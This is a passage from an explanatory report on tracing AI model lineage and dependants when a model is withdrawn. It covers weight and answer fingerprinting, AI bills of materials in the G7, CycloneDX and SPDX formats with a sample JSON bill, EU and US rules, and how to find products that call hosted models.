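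Shang and colleagues tried the test on more than 500 small image classifiers, on variants of Stable Diffusion 2, and on language models published on the Hub by other people. Of the language models, 27 were derived from Llama 3.1 8B and 51 from Qwen2.5 1.5B. In the Llama family, the test detected 97% of the true relationships and wrongly identified 2% of unrelated pairs as related. For Qwen, the figures were 99% and 1%. An older method that compares only the weights detected about 80% of the true relationships in each family, with false-positive rates of 33% for Llama and 21% for Qwen.

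Even a 2% false-positive rate is too high for searching the whole Hub. About 1.8 million models had no usable lineage link in February 2026, so testing them all against one withdrawn model would produce about 36,000 false matches. A program could avoid many of these by first checking that the architecture fits. The test is more useful for confirming a link that other evidence suggests.

A similarity score also means little until you know how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores for unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their tool prints such a comparison next to every score.

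The published accuracy figures may also be too optimistic for undocumented models, because researchers need to know the true parent to score an answer. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests only models with a declared base. Someone who hides a model's parent may also have altered the weights to disguise it, and few models in such a test set will have been altered this way.

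### Families with a missing member

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) presents a way to rebuild a family tree of models without their weights. It works for models whose server can report the probability the model assigns to each word of a given text. Fine-tuning a model on a task, such as translation, raises the probability it assigns to that task's training examples, and its descendants inherit most of the increase.

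A model should therefore show a large gain over its true parent on exactly one task, the one it was fine-tuned on. It should show gains over its grandparent on at least two tasks, and a loss relative to its own child on at least one. The program scores each possible parent as the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. A spanning-tree algorithm then picks the set of links with the highest total score.

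The researchers built 25 test trees of seven or nine models each, starting from two Llama models and one Qwen model with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The program found the right parent for 74% of models when it could use the actual training examples, and for 56% when it had to use similar ones. Calling every model a child of the root would have been right 32% of the time. The researchers also gave the program the root of each tree and the tasks that might have been used, information that someone investigating an undocumented model may not have. When they used distances between weights instead, they recovered every link in every tree, but not which of the two linked models was the parent. The new method is therefore mainly of interest when the weights are unavailable.

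It also assumes that the investigator has every model in the family, and the researchers did not test what happens when one is missing. Their scoring rule suggests an answer. In the four-model family above, suppose training on maths raised B's score by 0.5, training on translation raised its child D's by 0.6, and training on summarising raised its sibling C's by 0.4. If B is present, it scores 0.6 as the parent of D, because D improves on B only in translation.

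Now suppose B's owner has deleted it. Compared with A, its grandparent, D shows gains of 0.6 on translation and 0.5 on maths, so A scores 0.1. Compared with C, D shows the same two gains and a loss of 0.4 on summarising, so C also scores 0.1, even though it is not an ancestor of D. The algorithm must give D some parent, so a tiny measurement error would decide whether it chose A or C.

The weight-based method has a similar problem. If B were missing, it would attach D to A, because D is 4 away from A and 5 away from C. If A were missing, it would make B the root and treat C, B's sibling, as B's child.

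A skipped generation does little harm if the model being withdrawn is at the top of the family, because D still appears among A's descendants. A false link is worse, because anyone withdrawing B would warn C's users, who don't need the warning. A family may be missing models that their owners deleted, as well as intermediate versions that a company never published.

A program is safer if it can leave a parent unidentified. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a parent only if its estimated probability is at least 90%. Between 50% and 90%, the tool reports only that two models seem to belong to the same family. A dependency map can store that result as a link to a placeholder.

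### Identifying a model from its answers

The maker of a chatbot or coding tool may reveal neither the weights nor the name of the underlying model. An outsider trying to identify the model can then only send questions and study the answers, which researchers call black-box fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes this from watermarking, in which someone deliberately builds a signal into the model or its output. Fingerprinting relies on the model's ordinary behavior, so it doesn't require the developer's help.

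LLMmap, a 2025 tool, identifies a model by sending it eight carefully designed questions and comparing its answers with those of 42 known model versions. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) rates its accuracy as excellent but warns that a provider that wanted to hide its model could recognise the distinctive questions and send them to a different model.

Bruckner's own method uses questions that look like normal traffic. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, language models pick some numbers too often, and those numbers differ from model to model. The method makes ten requests of this kind, in four languages, for things like a number, a colour, an animal or a coin flip. It repeats most of them 30 times and compares how often each answer comes up. Bruckner collected these answer frequencies for 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, for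 less than $35 in total.

A model's closest match belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. This is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but a map that relied on it would have the wrong family in about two of every five entries. The method is better at checking whether a service runs the model it advertises. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate when it rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3% with the full set of questions and 10.6% with about 120.

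These checks also show that the model identifier in a program's code doesn't prove which model runs on the server. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to offer the same model, and in 10 pairs the answers differed more than would be expected from two different models. One company's flagship model was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. Bruckner also cites an audit by Gao and colleagues, in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's original weights.

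Finished products are harder to test than the services in this study. Bruckner could choose each model's instructions, set how random its answers were and turn off its reasoning. He excluded models whose hidden reasoning could not be turned off. Someone using a coding assistant usually has none of these controls, and the assistant may refuse to flip a coin. Fine-tuning may also change a model's most common answers, so a failed match doesn't prove that a product is unrelated to the suspected base.

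Another possible clue is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that a service counts in each request, because models from the same family often divide text in the same way. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method based on this clue. The method had a perfect result during development, but on models set aside in advance it produced a result in only half of the cases, and in those it identified only half of the related pairs.

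### Distillation, heavy retraining and private weights

Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. Shang and colleagues tried to work around this for small image classifiers by training a model with the parent's architecture to imitate the suspected copy, then comparing that model with the parent. This detected 76% of the best copies and 36% of the worst, though even the best were much less accurate than the parent. A missed distillation link matters less when a parent is withdrawn, because a distilled model such as Alpaca doesn't need its parent to run, though it may have learned the parent's defects.

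Heavy retraining weakens the evidence gradually. In Shang and colleagues' image classifiers, the similarity score was typically about 0.85 between a parent and its child, 0.55 between a model and its grandchild, and 0.4 one generation further down. Deleting half of a language model's weights also made its ancestry much harder to confirm, but badly damaged the model. Adding or removing whole layers is a simpler way to make a comparison fail. Bin Adil and Aamir don't compare models layer by layer when they have different numbers of layers, because a low score would look like evidence that the models were unrelated.

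If the weights are private, an outsider may need legal help. Shang and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could first gather evidence through the API, then ask a court for access to the weights. A government could also ask the company.

The coding tool Cursor shows how much can depend on such disclosures. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Cursor's Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is less clear how the link became known. *这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* (硬核半导, 2026), a Chinese article whose headline begins "This is Kimi", says developers discovered something about Composer 2 soon after its launch. This suggests that outsiders noticed the connection, but the account has too little detail to show what evidence they had or to count as a success for fingerprinting.

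In a November 2026 report on their investigation, two committees of the US House of Representatives said that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. No technical test could have revealed this plan. To enforce a US order against using Chinese models, officials would need to know which products contained them.

A product's parent model can also change from one version to the next. *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), a June blog post, reports that Composer 2.5 was also built on a Kimi K2 model, but that Cursor was training its successor from scratch. A dependency map should therefore attach the Kimi link, with a date and a source, to those versions of Composer rather than to Cursor as a whole.

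## Reading and writing an AI bill of materials

Cursor's maker knew from the start that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) gives a product's maker a standard way to record such facts, so that customers and regulators don't have to work them out from a model's weights or answers.

### From software bills to the G7 list

AIBOMs grew out of software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the packages in a program. If someone finds a security flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs contain that package. The US government published the first list of minimum contents for an SBOM in 2021. In 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI models are software and belong in SBOMs too, as Friedman and Leiserson recount in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

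The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out the general idea in a vision paper of June 2025, which Germany's BSI summarises in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Minimum Elements*, a list of what an "SBOM for AI" should contain. In its announcement of 13 May, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's ANSSI says the list will probably change as AI develops.

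The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. Most of the elements are for security teams, and fewer than half help identify what a withdrawal would affect.

| Cluster | Number of elements | Useful for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (about the bill itself) | 10 | Author, timestamp, dependency relationship |
| System level properties | 9 | System name, version, producer, components, data flow |
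| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Name, identifier, hash, provenance, dependency relationship |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | None |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | None |

The model's name, identifier and version show which model a product uses. The hash value, a short code calculated from the model's file, can confirm that two companies have exactly the same copy. A company that calls a hosted model doesn't have the file, so the G7 guidance is to enter "unknown". The most important entry for a hosted model is therefore the exact identifier that the product sends to the API, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. The G7 list allows company-specific identifiers like this one, but recommends common ones that work across databases.

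No separate element identifies a model's supplier. "Model producer" means the company that created the model, or several companies if others trained it further. A product that gets Claude from Anthropic and one that gets it through Amazon Bedrock could therefore have the same entry, even though the two services may retire the model on different dates. The "system data flow" element can list the external APIs a system uses, so an author could name the reseller there.

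A model's parent has no element of its own either and belongs under "model description", alongside the model's capabilities and limitations. The G7 examples cover models used for distillation as well as fine-tuning. A program can easily miss the parent's name in a paragraph of text.

The "dependency relationship" element can also record a parent, but it covers both software that includes a component and software largely derived from other software. These links differ because a product stops working without a component it needs to run, whereas a full fine-tune doesn't need its parent. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the general list for SBOMs in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which defines a dependency more narrowly as a component that another needs to operate. Anyone combining bills written to the two lists would have to check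 which meaning each author intended.

The remaining elements, such as the statistical properties of a dataset or the system's uptime, don't help to find dependants. A few, including the context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and the types of input the model accepts, could help in choosing a replacement model.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX record a model

The G7 list covers what to record but not how to write it in a file. Most bills use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. The OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, runs CycloneDX. The standards body Ecma International adopted CycloneDX version 1.7 in December 2025, according to its *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, which gained sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.

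| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | A package with extra fields from the AI profile |
| Parent model | An entry under "ancestors" in the component's pedigree | A separate record linking the two models |
| Dataset | An entry in the model card, or a separate component | A package with extra fields from the Dataset profile, linked to the model |
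| Remote service | An entry in the list of services | The Service profile, new in version 3.1 |

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends identifying models on Hugging Face by package URL, a standard identifier that combines the repository's name with the code for one exact version of its files. The Hub's base_model field lacks this code. A package URL can also identify a single file, which is useful when a repository holds several quantizations of the same model. However, the guide's example of a model with a parent gives the parent's package URL without a version, so people who copy the example will also omit the version.

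CycloneDX has separate fields for a model's manufacturer and its supplier. In the guide's example, Alibaba Cloud is the manufacturer of Qwen-7B and Hugging Face is the supplier. The maker of a product that uses Claude through Bedrock could enter Anthropic as the manufacturer and Amazon as the supplier. The G7 list has no direct way to record this distinction.

A CycloneDX pedigree can also list a model's known descendants. Few other records link a model to those derived from it, which is the information needed when a model is withdrawn. However, a developer can list only the descendants it knows about when it writes the bill. For a family such as Qwen3-8B's, with thousands of models made by unrelated developers, the list would be out of date within days.

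SPDX stores each link between two items as a separate record, with a type such as "trained on" or "descendant of". These records are close to the edges of a dependency map, so converting them takes little work. The AI profile is less relevant because its fields for the model's type, limitations, energy use and industry don't identify a parent or a provider.

The formats differ most on hosted models. CycloneDX has a services list for the external APIs that a program may call, which records each API's address and whether it requires a login. SPDX added its Service profile only in the first release candidate of version 3.1. SPDX (2026) announced the candidate in January and warned that features might change before the final release. The candidate also raised the number of link types from 59 to 76 (Bennet, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, 2026). For a product that depends mainly on hosted models, CycloneDX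 is the safer choice until SPDX tools support the new profile.

### A bill for a support chatbot

Suppose a firm called Example Helpdesk sells a support chatbot. A fine-tune of Qwen3-8B, which the firm trained on its own customers' tickets, sorts incoming questions by topic. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes the answers. A short CycloneDX bill for the chatbot could look like this, with invented and shortened version codes:

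```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "chatbot",
      "name": "Support Chatbot",
      "version": "4.2",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Helpdesk" }
    }
  },
  "services": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "claude-api",
      "name": "Claude API",
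      "provider": { "name": "Anthropic" }
    }
  ],
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "answer-writer",
      "name": "claude-opus-4-5-20251101",
      "version": "20251101",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Anthropic" }
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "ticket-sorter",
      "name": "example-helpdesk/ticket-sorter",
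      "version": "8c21f0e",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Helpdesk" },
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "Qwen/Qwen3-8B",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen3-8B@41d7b9a"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "tickets-2025" } ]
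        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "tickets-2025",
      "name": "Customer support tickets, 2025",
      "version": "3"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "chatbot", "dependsOn": ["claude-api", "ticket-sorter"] },
    { "ref": "claude-api", "dependsOn": ["answer-writer"] }
  ]
}
```

Reading the bill starts with the dependencies at the bottom. The chatbot needs the Claude API and the ticket sorter, and the API is useful to it only while Anthropic serves claude-opus-4-5-20251101. When Anthropic retires that version on 22 January 2027, the chatbot will stop writing answers unless Example Helpdesk has changed the identifier first.

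Qwen3-8B is an ancestor of the ticket sorter but doesn't appear under the dependencies, because the firm made a full fine-tune and keeps its own copy. If the sorter were an adapter, the firm should also list Qwen3-8B as a component and add a line showing that the sorter depends on it.

The hosted model takes up two entries, one for the service and one for the model. The service entry shows whether the firm gets the model from Anthropic or from a reseller, and the model entry shows which model retirement affects the firm.

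Some facts that matter for withdrawal have no obvious place in the bill. It doesn't show whether the chatbot has a fallback model, or how much of the product would still work without Claude. CycloneDX allows custom properties, so a firm could use one to record a fallback, but other people's software wouldn't check for it.

The bill also describes the product only as it was when the bill was written. CISA's guidance calls for a new SBOM with each version or update of a product, but the firm could switch to another Claude model by editing one line in a settings file, without releasing a new version. Friedman and Leiserson warn that an AIBOM can't fully capture what a system is doing at a given moment, especially when it includes agents that choose their own tools and services. If the chatbot sent easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, a bill could list both models but not how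 many questions each one answered.

### Data bills and withdrawn datasets

A data bill of materials is the equivalent record for a dataset. It can be a separate document or part of an AIBOM, like the entry for the support tickets above. The fields in the G7 list include the dataset's name, identifier, hash, licence, sensitivity and origin, and any other dataset it largely derives from.

Taking down a dataset usually has no immediate effect on a model already trained on it, because the model runs without the data. There are three main exceptions. A product that looks things up in the dataset while answering, as many support chatbots do with a company's help pages, loses that source at once. If a developer regularly retrains its model on the latest version of the dataset, the next training run fails. And if the dataset was withdrawn because of a fault, such as poisoned images or records that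 nobody had the right to use, the model may have learned from the faulty data. It would keep running, but its developer might need to check, retrain or withdraw it, and so might anyone with a fine-tuned version of it.

To trace this third kind of effect, a map needs edges from datasets to models and a record of which dataset version each model used. Records added to a dataset in June can't affect a model trained in March. The dataset's hash can identify the version if the developer recorded it at the time of training.

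Data bills can also reveal dependencies between models. The G7 list includes the methods used to create synthetic data. If the researchers who made Alpaca had published such a bill, it would have shown that an OpenAI model generated the training answers. The map could then have linked that model to the dataset and the dataset to Alpaca, a connection that comparing weights would not have revealed.

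A bill may be wrong, or describe a dataset that has changed since. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, proposes signed records that connect each dataset to the training code and the resulting weights. Each record contains a hash, so if someone later alters the data or the weights, a check against the record fails. *TAIBOM* criticises CycloneDX and SPDX for lacking such connections. This is partly unfair, since a CycloneDX model card can point to a specific version of a dataset, as in the chatbot's bill, but nothing in that bill proves that the firm used those tickets. Signing doesn't fully prove it either, because a developer can sign a false statement. The signature shows only who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

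### The quality of generated bills

Few companies will write AIBOMs by hand, so the quality of these files depends on the programs that generate them. The largest test so far, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covered 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. It used OWASP's AIBOM generator, which reads a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX bill and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no bill scored more than 68.7.

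The score is a poor indicator of whether a bill is useful for withdrawal, because up to 20 points are for required fields, such as the bill's own format and serial number, that the generator fills in itself. The individual fields are more informative.

| Information | Share of bills containing it |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 59% |
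| Training datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Generated bills are therefore reliable for identifying a model on the Hub, but much less reliable for tracing where it came from. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Since the G7 list puts a model's parent in its description, many bills probably don't name one. Erfan and colleagues collected information on base models from the Hub, but they don't report how many bills included a parent. The generator uses the same model cards as the searches described earlier, so it is unlikely to supply a parent that the uploader left out.

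The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every bill, although many model cards discuss intended use. The researchers acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have affected the results. The gaps also tend to occur together. Among models with both a paper and a declared dataset, 49% of bills mentioned technical limitations, compared with 7% among models with neither.

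A generator can do better with access to a company's own systems. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that produces SPDX bills from MLflow, a tool developers use to log training runs. The program copies facts such as settings and test results from the logs, and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields from the project's code and documentation. In a trial on eight open-source projects, the researchers rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and another 32% as good, with only minor omissions.

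The fields copied from logs were all correct, while the language model sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. The trial was small, and the researchers both added MLflow to the projects and graded their own tool. Still, it suggests that a generator should copy the identifiers of models and their parent models from logs or settings files, and never rely on a language model to supply them.

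Different generators may also produce different bills for the same product. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AIBOM generators, but several groups have compared tools for ordinary SBOMs, which have had years longer to mature. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used tools on more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects, checking the results against lockfiles, which record exactly which packages a project installs. The tools found different packages and recorded different amounts of information about each one. Prado and colleagues concluded that many of these differences come from unclear standards, so fixing bugs in the tools wouldn't remove them.

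*Beyond Compliance* (2026) compares the SBOM tools of GitHub and Microsoft. The tools agreed on most packages in most programming languages, but in PHP projects they had only 43% of packages in common, and GitHub's tool alone found another 50.5%. They agreed less often when the comparison included version numbers. This is worrying for AI models, because whether a retirement notice applies depends on the exact version. According to *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), SBOM tools are also inaccurate about suppliers and licences. The standards for AI models are newer and looser than those for packages, so AIBOM generators will probably disagree at least as much. Anyone who receives bills from many companies should record which tool made each one, and should not treat a model's absence from a bill as proof that the product doesn't use it.

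### Who has to produce a bill

No law in the G7 countries or the EU requires an AIBOM by name. The G7 list and CISA's updated list for SBOMs are both voluntary. CISA's list covers AI software and online services but adds no fields specific to AI. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

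The AI Act requires documentation at two points in the supply chain. Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. This documentation includes the model's release date, architecture, licence and accepted inputs, and some information about its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

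The model's provider gives this information to product makers. A firm like Example Helpdesk can use it to fill in its bill, but neither Anthropic nor a regulator can learn from it that the chatbot exists.

The second requirement concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their makers must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the Act. Friedman and Leiserson summarise this as covering a system's architecture, software components, training methods and data. It also covers any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the maker used or modified them. A regulator that asked for these files could find out which model a product contains. But the files are not necessarily machine-readable, each maker keeps its own, and most AI products are not high-risk.

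The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a real bill of materials. From December 2027, according to Prado and colleagues, it will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must cover at least a product's direct dependencies, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. Since September 2026, the act has also required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

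These SBOMs might not show which models a product uses. The tools that generate them look for packages in a project's metadata files, so for a product that uses Claude they would typically list Anthropic's client library but not the model. CISA's guidance also allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. A regulator with access to all the SBOMs could therefore list products that probably use some Claude model, then ask their makers which one. The list would miss products that reach Claude through a reseller's library, and the act generally doesn't cover services that run entirely online. Financial and government registers collect some of the missing information for particular sectors.

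### The case for requiring bills, and the objections

Friedman and Leiserson wrote *Driving AI Transparency* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman previously led the US government's efforts to promote SBOMs, so he knows the subject well but is hardly neutral. They argue that AIBOMs have stalled because nobody has agreed on what one must contain, so customers don't know what to ask for and software companies don't know what to build.

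They don't think the G7 list solves this problem. The agencies that wrote it describe it as not mandatory, so it can't serve as a minimum, and some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too vague for two companies to fill in the same way. They also criticise the agencies for drawing it up without broad public participation. Their own starting list has 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models. Their list would suit withdrawal better than the G7 list because it has separate fields for a model's supplier, its original developer and the models it derives from.

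The memo combines two ways of getting companies to produce bills. On the supply side, developers, cloud companies, customers and governments would agree on a standard list. On the demand side, government contracts and regulations would start to require information about components. Friedman and Leiserson think either could work, but that relying on only one would be risky. Discussions about a standard could drag on if no customer were waiting for the result. If governments demanded bills before a standard existed, vendors would have to rewrite the same facts for each customer and might fight the requirement.

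The memo's draft law gives officials 540 days to settle the list and another 180 days to have it written into procurement rules. Even if a legislature had passed the law when the memo came out in June 2026, the rules would not have changed until mid-2028. At the current pace, many of today's models will be retired before the first required bills of materials arrive.

In the meantime, the memo suggests that contracts require vendors to keep an internal inventory of the software, models, datasets and services in their AI systems, and to answer questions about it. As a precedent, US law requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies. If a model were withdrawn, a government department could ask each of its contractors whether anything they sell it uses that model. This could work without a standard format, and would be quick if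 the inventories were accurate. But the department would learn only about its own contractors, and would have to trust their answers. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this risk and point to outside certification and penalties for false claims.

One objection to disclosure is that it reveals trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson accept that many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as secret, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They propose keeping the fields and marking the information as missing. In its updated SBOM guidance, CISA also asks SBOM authors to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. This distinction would be valuable in a dependency map because a regulator can demand only the information that an author knows and is withholding.

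The argument for secrecy is stronger for training data than for the name of a hosted model. A map used to prepare for a model's withdrawal doesn't need to include Anthropic's training data, only the fact that the chatbot calls Claude Opus 4.5. A firm may still prefer to hide the model's name, for example because customers might go straight to Anthropic. It could give the name to a regulator in confidence, but its customers would still depend on someone else to warn them of a withdrawal.

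Another concern is the work of producing and handling these bills. Friedman and Leiserson themselves warn that unclear requirements could lead companies to collect data of little value and slow the adoption of AI. CISA notes that online services change so often that a new bill for every change could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. The usual reply is that automation will make bills easy to produce once everyone uses the same fields. The results for generated bills support this for names and versions, but not for lineage or descriptions. There is also little evidence on how much companies lose by not having a bill. Pepe and colleagues illustrate the loss with a fictional German medical firm that loses €26.2 million directly after an audit.

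A bill of materials used only to prepare for a model's withdrawal could take little work. A firm with one product and two models has to record a few facts, most of which are already in its settings files, and update them when it changes a model. Documenting every dataset and security measure on the G7 list would take far more work.

Finally, a bill could help attackers. Someone who discovered how to make a certain model leak private data could search published bills for products that use it. CISA allows access controls, as long as they don't stop authorised organisations from sharing the information or loading it into their security tools. This works reasonably well when a supplier sends a bill to one customer. But a dependency map needs bills from many suppliers in one place, and a break-in there would expose all of them.

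Whoever runs such a pool could reduce the damage by leaving out the descriptions of security controls and known vulnerabilities on the G7 list, which would be among the most useful entries for an attacker and aren't necessary for a withdrawal map. The operator could also answer questions about one model at a time instead of handing out complete bills. CycloneDX is developing a similar interface for individual suppliers, the Transparency Exchange API, which lets customers fetch a product's bills or ask a specific question about it. It announced the interface alongside version 2.0 of its format, which it planned to release in autumn 2026. In that version, a bill can also record who reached each conclusion, how, when and with what confidence, so a map could distinguish a supplier's own statement from an outsider's guess.

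## Finding products that call a model through an API

Few companies publish AI bills of materials yet, so finding out which products call Claude Opus 4.5 means searching records that companies keep for other reasons, such as billing, data protection and financial supervision. Products that call a hosted model are the hardest part of a dependency map to fill in, because the only trace of the model in the product is a line of code or a setting, usually on a company's private servers. Open-weight models are easier to trace because they usually have a public page, and a product that runs one needs a copy of its files.

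### The companies in between

Requests often reach a model through other companies. Lending Agent's *Sub-processors* describes a typical chain. A broker uses Lending Agent's AI agents, which run on servers belonging to the hosting company Vercel. The broker's data then goes to Anthropic, either directly or through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to models from several providers. If the request goes through the gateway, Anthropic may see Vercel's account instead of Lending Agent's.

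Knowing which gateway a product uses doesn't identify the model. Cloudflare (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Groq and Google among the companies that process data for its own AI Gateway. A product maker that mentioned only Cloudflare could be using models from one or more of them.

Even the product's maker may not know who runs the model. According to LLM Gateway's *Sub-processor List*, the company adds AI providers continuously, without the 30 days' notice it gives for its other suppliers, and doesn't disclose who some of them are. If customers leave automatic routing on, LLM Gateway may send their requests to a new provider. It advises anyone handling personal data to restrict their requests to named providers, which would also make a dependency map more reliable.

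Cloud companies and consultancies also pass models on to their clients. The map by Cen and colleagues shows that in August 2026 IBM was building GPT-5.6 and other OpenAI products into IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform it uses to deliver consulting work. An IBM client could depend on GPT-5.6 without dealing with OpenAI.

There appears to be no general public register of which products call which models. Ecosystem Graphs was an attempt at one, but it seems to be dormant. The map by Cen and colleagues is current, but it links companies rather than products, and about 80% of the relationships it records in a given month rest on only one document. The remaining sources are each partial.

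| Source | What it shows | Who can see it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's account and billing logs | Which accounts call each model, and how much | The provider; customers see their own | Products and users behind an account; calls through other platforms |
| Cloud marketplaces | Products for sale and, sometimes, their models | Anyone; only the operator and seller see the buyers | Products sold elsewhere |
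| Public code | Model identifiers and client libraries | Anyone | Commercial products; models named in private settings |
| Routing services' rankings | Apps that send a model the most traffic | Anyone | Calls that don't use the service |
| Sub-processor lists and privacy policies | Companies that receive personal data | Usually anyone | The model's version; any fallback |
| DORA registers | Financial firms' technology suppliers | The firm and its supervisors | Other industries; the model |
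| Government AI inventories | Public bodies' uses of AI | Mostly public | Exempt uses; often the model |
| Registries of agent tools | Tools that models can use | Anyone | Which models and products use them |

### What the provider knows

The provider's own logs are the best single source. Anthropic, for example, can use its billing records to list every account that called Claude Opus 4.5 through its own API last month, with the exact version and an email address for each, which no outsider can do.

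However, one account doesn't always mean one product. A company might use one account for five products, or have separate accounts for testing and for live customers. If 300 shops use Example Helpdesk's chatbot, Anthropic sees one customer, Example Helpdesk. Providers let developers attach an anonymous code for each end user, mainly to help trace abuse, but these codes would show at most how many people were using the account.

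A provider could also identify some products by searching the text of requests, since many begin with instructions such as "You are the support assistant for" followed by a shop's name. But its privacy terms may not allow this, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep the text.

Recent traffic can also mislead. A tax tool that calls the model only in April wouldn't appear in December's logs, and neither would a product that uses Claude Opus 4.5 only when its main model fails. If Claude Opus 4.5 were withdrawn, nobody would notice that the product had lost its fallback until it was needed. A researcher who sends the model a million test questions will look like a major dependant, though nothing breaks when the tests stop. A list covering a full year, with the number of days each account was active, would prevent many of these errors.

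When a product calls a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, the platform holds the customer records. Amazon has told Bedrock customers that the models' developers can't see their prompts. A complete list of the accounts using Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore need records from Anthropic, every cloud company that resells the model and every gateway. Each would then have to ask its business customers which products were affected. Companies are unlikely to give their customer lists to a competitor, but they could each send their customers the same warning, or give the lists to a regulator in confidence.

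The large cloud companies also run marketplaces where other firms sell software. A seller may advertise which model its product uses, especially if the model is well known, but often describes the product only as "AI-powered". The cloud company knows who bought each product through its marketplace, so it could help find indirect dependants such as the shops that use the chatbot. But some buyers may have stopped using the product.

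### Searching public code

Public code is the best place for an outsider to find an exact model identifier. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, show how to do this at scale for models on Hugging Face. In February 2025 they searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for 363 patterns of code that load a model using one of 23 Python libraries. The search engine they used covers projects with at least five stars (a star is a user's bookmark).

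A program then read each matching file, found the command that loads the model and worked out the model's name. It could trace a name stored in a variable earlier in the file, as long as the name appeared somewhere in the code. The researchers dropped projects that imported a library without loading a model, and those whose model name they couldn't work out. This left 28,065 projects, of which they matched 12,180 to 3,988 language models on Hugging Face.

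The same approach should work for hosted models, with the provider's client library in place of Hugging Face's. These four lines could all lead to Claude Opus 4.5:

```
model = "claude-opus-4-5-20251101"     # the exact version
model = "claude-opus-4-5"              # a shorter name for the same version
model = "anthropic/claude-opus-4.5"    # the name used by OpenRouter
model = os.environ["CHAT_MODEL"]       # the name is in a private setting
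```

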